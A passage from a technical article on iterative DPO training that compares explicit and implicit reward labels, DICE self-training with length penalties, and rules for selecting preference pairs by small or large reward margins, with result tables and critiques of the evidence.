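The formula for the best policy shows what happens to errors when the implicit reward does the scoring. Call the original reference model π₀ and the DPO-trained policy π₁, so the implicit reward is β log(π₁/π₀). Suppose the labels in the next round follow the Bradley-Terry model with this reward, β stays the same, and π₁ becomes the reference model. The best policy is then

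π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · [π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second round therefore repeats the first round's change in log-probabilities. In the pair worked through earlier, the first round raised the log-probability gap from −20 to −17, so the second would raise it to −14. If the first round had wrongly lowered the gap to −23, the second would lower it to −26. Labelling the higher-scored answer as the certain winner can push the policy further still.

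Another round may still help if the first one stopped too early, and the new pairs contain answers that the policy itself writes. But reward accuracy on self-labelled pairs can't show whether the labels are right, because it only measures how often the new policy agrees with the old one.

### Explicit and implicit labels compared

Lin and colleagues tested how much the choice of scorer matters. They again trained Gemma 2B both ways on UltraFeedback, then used each resulting scorer for two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

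| Scorer | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Iterative training raised the win rate by 3.8 points when the explicit reward model labeled the new data and by 1.0 when the implicit reward did. The explicit model was only 3.6 points more accurate on other datasets, so a small difference in accuracy may greatly affect how much a policy gains from new labels. However, the 2.7-point difference in gains is suggestive, not conclusive, because the table appears to give single runs and a win rate near 12% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

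### Self-training with safeguards

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger gains from implicit rewards. Its method, DICE, samples 16 answers per prompt and pairs the best with the worst. It has two safeguards.

DICE's first safeguard is a length penalty, which subtracts α times an answer's length from its implicit reward. Without the penalty, the preferred answers in the new pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and α is chosen to bring that difference close to zero. The second safeguard, experience replay, mixes in some of the original preference pairs. These made up half the data for Zephyr 7B and a tenth for a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B.

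The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for DICE and two alternatives. One continues DPO on the original pairs, and the other prompts the model to grade its own answers from 0 to 5.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Original pairs, two rounds | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Prompted self-grading, two rounds | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE, one round | 19.0% | 25.1% |
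| DICE, two rounds | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| DICE, three rounds | 14.0% | 20.6% |

Two rounds of DICE raised two models' win rates by 8.0 and 9.4 points. A third round removed most of the gain in both. We would expect this if errors build up, but Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed.

Most of the benefit depended on the length penalty. Without the penalty or replay, one round raised Zephyr's win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. The penalty alone brought it to 18.9%, replay alone to 15.9%, and both to 19.0%. When training used no replay, doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. If Lin and colleagues' implicit labels had no length correction, length bias may explain part of their smaller gain.

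Using the implicit reward for reinforcement learning helped much less than using it to label data, though the researchers did little tuning. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose to 13.3%, but its raw win rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared the implicit reward's labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The labels matched on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. They conclude that the implicit reward has an advantage on its own model's answers.

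The choice of pairs may explain some of that advantage. The 500 pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built, so each probably consisted of the answers that the implicit reward, after the length penalty, scored highest and lowest out of 16. The pairs were not selected by the explicit models' scores. GPT-4o agreed with about 70% of the labels on these pairs. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, that corresponds to only about 57% agreement on randomly chosen pairs.

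Asking a model to judge its own answers can be even less reliable. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B-Base compare its own correct solutions to school maths problems. Its rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with those of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. DPO on the self-judged pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 7.7 when the larger model supplied the labels. Ranking the solutions by how confidently the small model had predicted their tokens raised the correlation to 0.56 and the gain to 3.3 points. Like DICE's results, this suggests that a model's probabilities can contain information missing from its stated judgements, although the confidence score isn't an implicit reward.

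### Keeping pairs with small margins

Developers can also use implicit margins to choose which existing pairs to train on. This leaves the labels unchanged, but an error in the margin can lead developers to remove a useful pair or keep a harmful one.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. A separate preference-tuned model, the selector, computes these margins. They argue that among pairs with non-negative margins, those near zero are the most informative because they have the largest gradient weights.

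This argument has two weaknesses. First, the weights depend on the margins of the model being trained, not the selector's, and they usually all start at one half. Second, the rule ranks pairs by signed margin, starting with the most negative. If the selector's reward accuracy is 90% or lower, every pair in the lowest 10% has a margin of zero or less. The rule therefore probably keeps the pairs whose labels the selector's margins contradict most strongly, rather than the pairs with margins closest to zero.

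The results are nonetheless mildly positive. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% of margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

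The selected pairs beat random ones on all four datasets, but only by about a point each, which is less than the standard error of a single win rate. Training on random pairs also came within 1.3 points of training on the full dataset, and did better on Skywork. Much of the reduction in data is therefore possible because the datasets are redundant, rather than because of the selection rule.

Selection had a clearer effect on explicit reward models. A model trained on the selected 10% of the Skywork data scored 75.9% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random 10% and 78.1% for all pairs. Choosing the longest pairs gave 73.0%, so length explains only part of the gain. But on the reasoning section, the model trained on the selected 10% had an accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the model trained on all pairs.

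### Keeping pairs with large margins

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that noisy labels make a model learn less, and that choosing pairs with large margins counteracts this. Their method, BeeS, combines an external margin from an explicit reward model with an implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.

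BeeS converts each margin to a number p between 0 and 1. A margin of −2 or less becomes 0, a margin at or above an upper limit becomes 1, and values in between scale linearly. The combined score is

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If the upper limit is 8, a pair whose margins are both 6 has p = 0.8 for each margin and a combined score of 0.94. If one margin is 6 and the other is 0, the combined score is 0.5. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if neither source gives it a low margin.

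The researchers kept 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained two versions of Llama 3 8B. They also used a version of the dataset with answers sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and answers | Random 10% | External margin | Implicit margin | Combined | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original answers | 12.3% | 16.6% | 19.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
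| Instruct, original answers | 22.7% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Base, Llama's answers | 11.6% | 21.1% | 18.9% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Instruct, Llama's answers | 31.5% | 35.1% | 33.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The combined rule beat training on all pairs by 1.4 to 4.1 points. It beat the better of the two single margins by at most 1.3 points, but which margin was better depended on the dataset, so combining them mainly protects against relying on the wrong one. BeeS beat training on the full dataset by 8.0 points on Mistral 7B and 6.5 on Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 0.2 on Qwen2.5 14B.

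BeeS can also filter pairs in iterative DPO. In each round, an external reward model labelled about 20,000 pairs and BeeS kept 5,000 of them, so the implicit reward affected the selection but not the labels. After three rounds, the Instruct model's length-controlled win rate was 48.5%, compared with 44.5% without filtering.

### Why the two rules conflict

Deng, Zhong and colleagues also tested small and negative margins directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

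| Pairs kept | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Highest combined scores | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with very negative margins did severe damage on all three datasets. This is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' results, since their rule ranks such pairs first. Differences in how the selectors were trained may explain some of the discrepancy. A selector trained on a sample of the same dataset gives negative margins to pairs whose labels don't fit the dataset's usual pattern, and many of those labels may be wrong. A selector trained on other data may give a pair a negative margin only because it learned different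 preferences. Knowing how many of Qi and colleagues' selected pairs had negative margins would help settle the question.

Selecting pairs with high implicit margins isn't always safe either. On Reddit summaries, choosing pairs by implicit margin alone did worse than choosing them at random. The problem doesn't show up in the training loss, which fell about as fast on pairs with the most negative margins as on pairs with the most positive ones.

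Large-margin selection can also lead to over-training. With β at 0.01 and two passes over 6,000 high-margin pairs, Llama and Mistral models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, log-probabilities fell from about −400 to −1,400 for preferred answers and from −600 to −4,600 for rejected ones. These changes give a reward margin of about 30, so the pairs would have looked thoroughly learned. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass avoided the problem.

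Another reason for the conflict is that a margin doesn't measure how good the preferred answer is. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, the implicit reward that minimises the DPO loss is, up to a constant for each prompt,

log(probability of the answer among preferred answers / probability among rejected answers)

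Any selection rule changes these two probabilities and therefore the reward that the policy learns. In experiments, raising the quality of the preferred answers improved the policy even when the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers stayed the same, while changing only the rejected answers made little difference. Selecting pairs with large margins may work largely because it tends to keep pairs whose preferred answers are better.

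### When implicit rewards share their errors

Deng, Zhong and colleagues found that implicit and external margins barely correlate. Many pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external margins, and vice versa. But implicit margins from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely.

The weak correlation doesn't show that either margin is inaccurate. If every label were right and each source made independent errors on 30% of pairs, knowing the sign of one margin wouldn't help predict the sign of the other. But some pairs are clearer than others, so two good measures of quality should tend to give large margins to the same pairs.

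Similarly, the Llama models may agree closely because they both recognise the clearer pairs, or because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers or particular wording. Suppose two sources are each 80% likely to be right about a pair, and they agree. The probability that they are right rises to 94% if their errors are independent, but stays at 80% if they always make the same errors. The BeeS formula assumes independence, so applying it to two similar implicit rewards would overstate how reliable the labels are.

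When models rank pairs similarly, a small selector can stand in for a large one and save compute. Qi and colleagues tried selectors from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 families, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench. They infer that the same pairs are difficult for different models, although similar scores don't prove that the selectors chose the same pairs. If the selectors share their errors, replacing one with another would leave the same mistakes in the data. Checking a sample against human judgments or a different kind of reward model would be more informative than switching selectors.

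Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, favour pairs whose explicit margin is well above the policy's current implicit margin, taking the gap as a sign that the policy still has something to learn. They report better results than with either margin alone. BeeS treats a pair with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one in the opposite way, because it takes the small implicit margin as a reason to doubt the label.

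*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) relates a pair's implicit margin to its influence, which is an estimate of how training on the pair affects validation performance. The margin correlated positively with influence in two small models and takes much less compute. The paper also estimates influence by comparing the pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a model trained on the validation set. This second estimate also takes little compute and has the advantage of using validation preferences directly.

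### How much the threshold matters

Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap between two answers' scores, using GPT-4o's ratings from 0 to 6 instead of implicit rewards. Preferred answers had to score at least 5. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds at each minimum gap. The win rates are against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Minimum score gap | Pairs kept | Average score of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
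|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 removed almost 99% of the pairs but changed the length-controlled win rate by only 1.5 points. Across all thresholds, the win rate varied by 2.4 points, which could be noise in single runs. As the threshold rose, the rejected answers became much worse, but the average score of preferred answers stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. The flat win rates therefore fit Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of preferred answers matters most.

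The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because a higher threshold also means fewer training updates. It also doesn't show that implicit margins would work equally well as a filter. GPT-4o assigned the scores, so a pair could pass the threshold even if the policy's implicit reward favoured the wrong answer.
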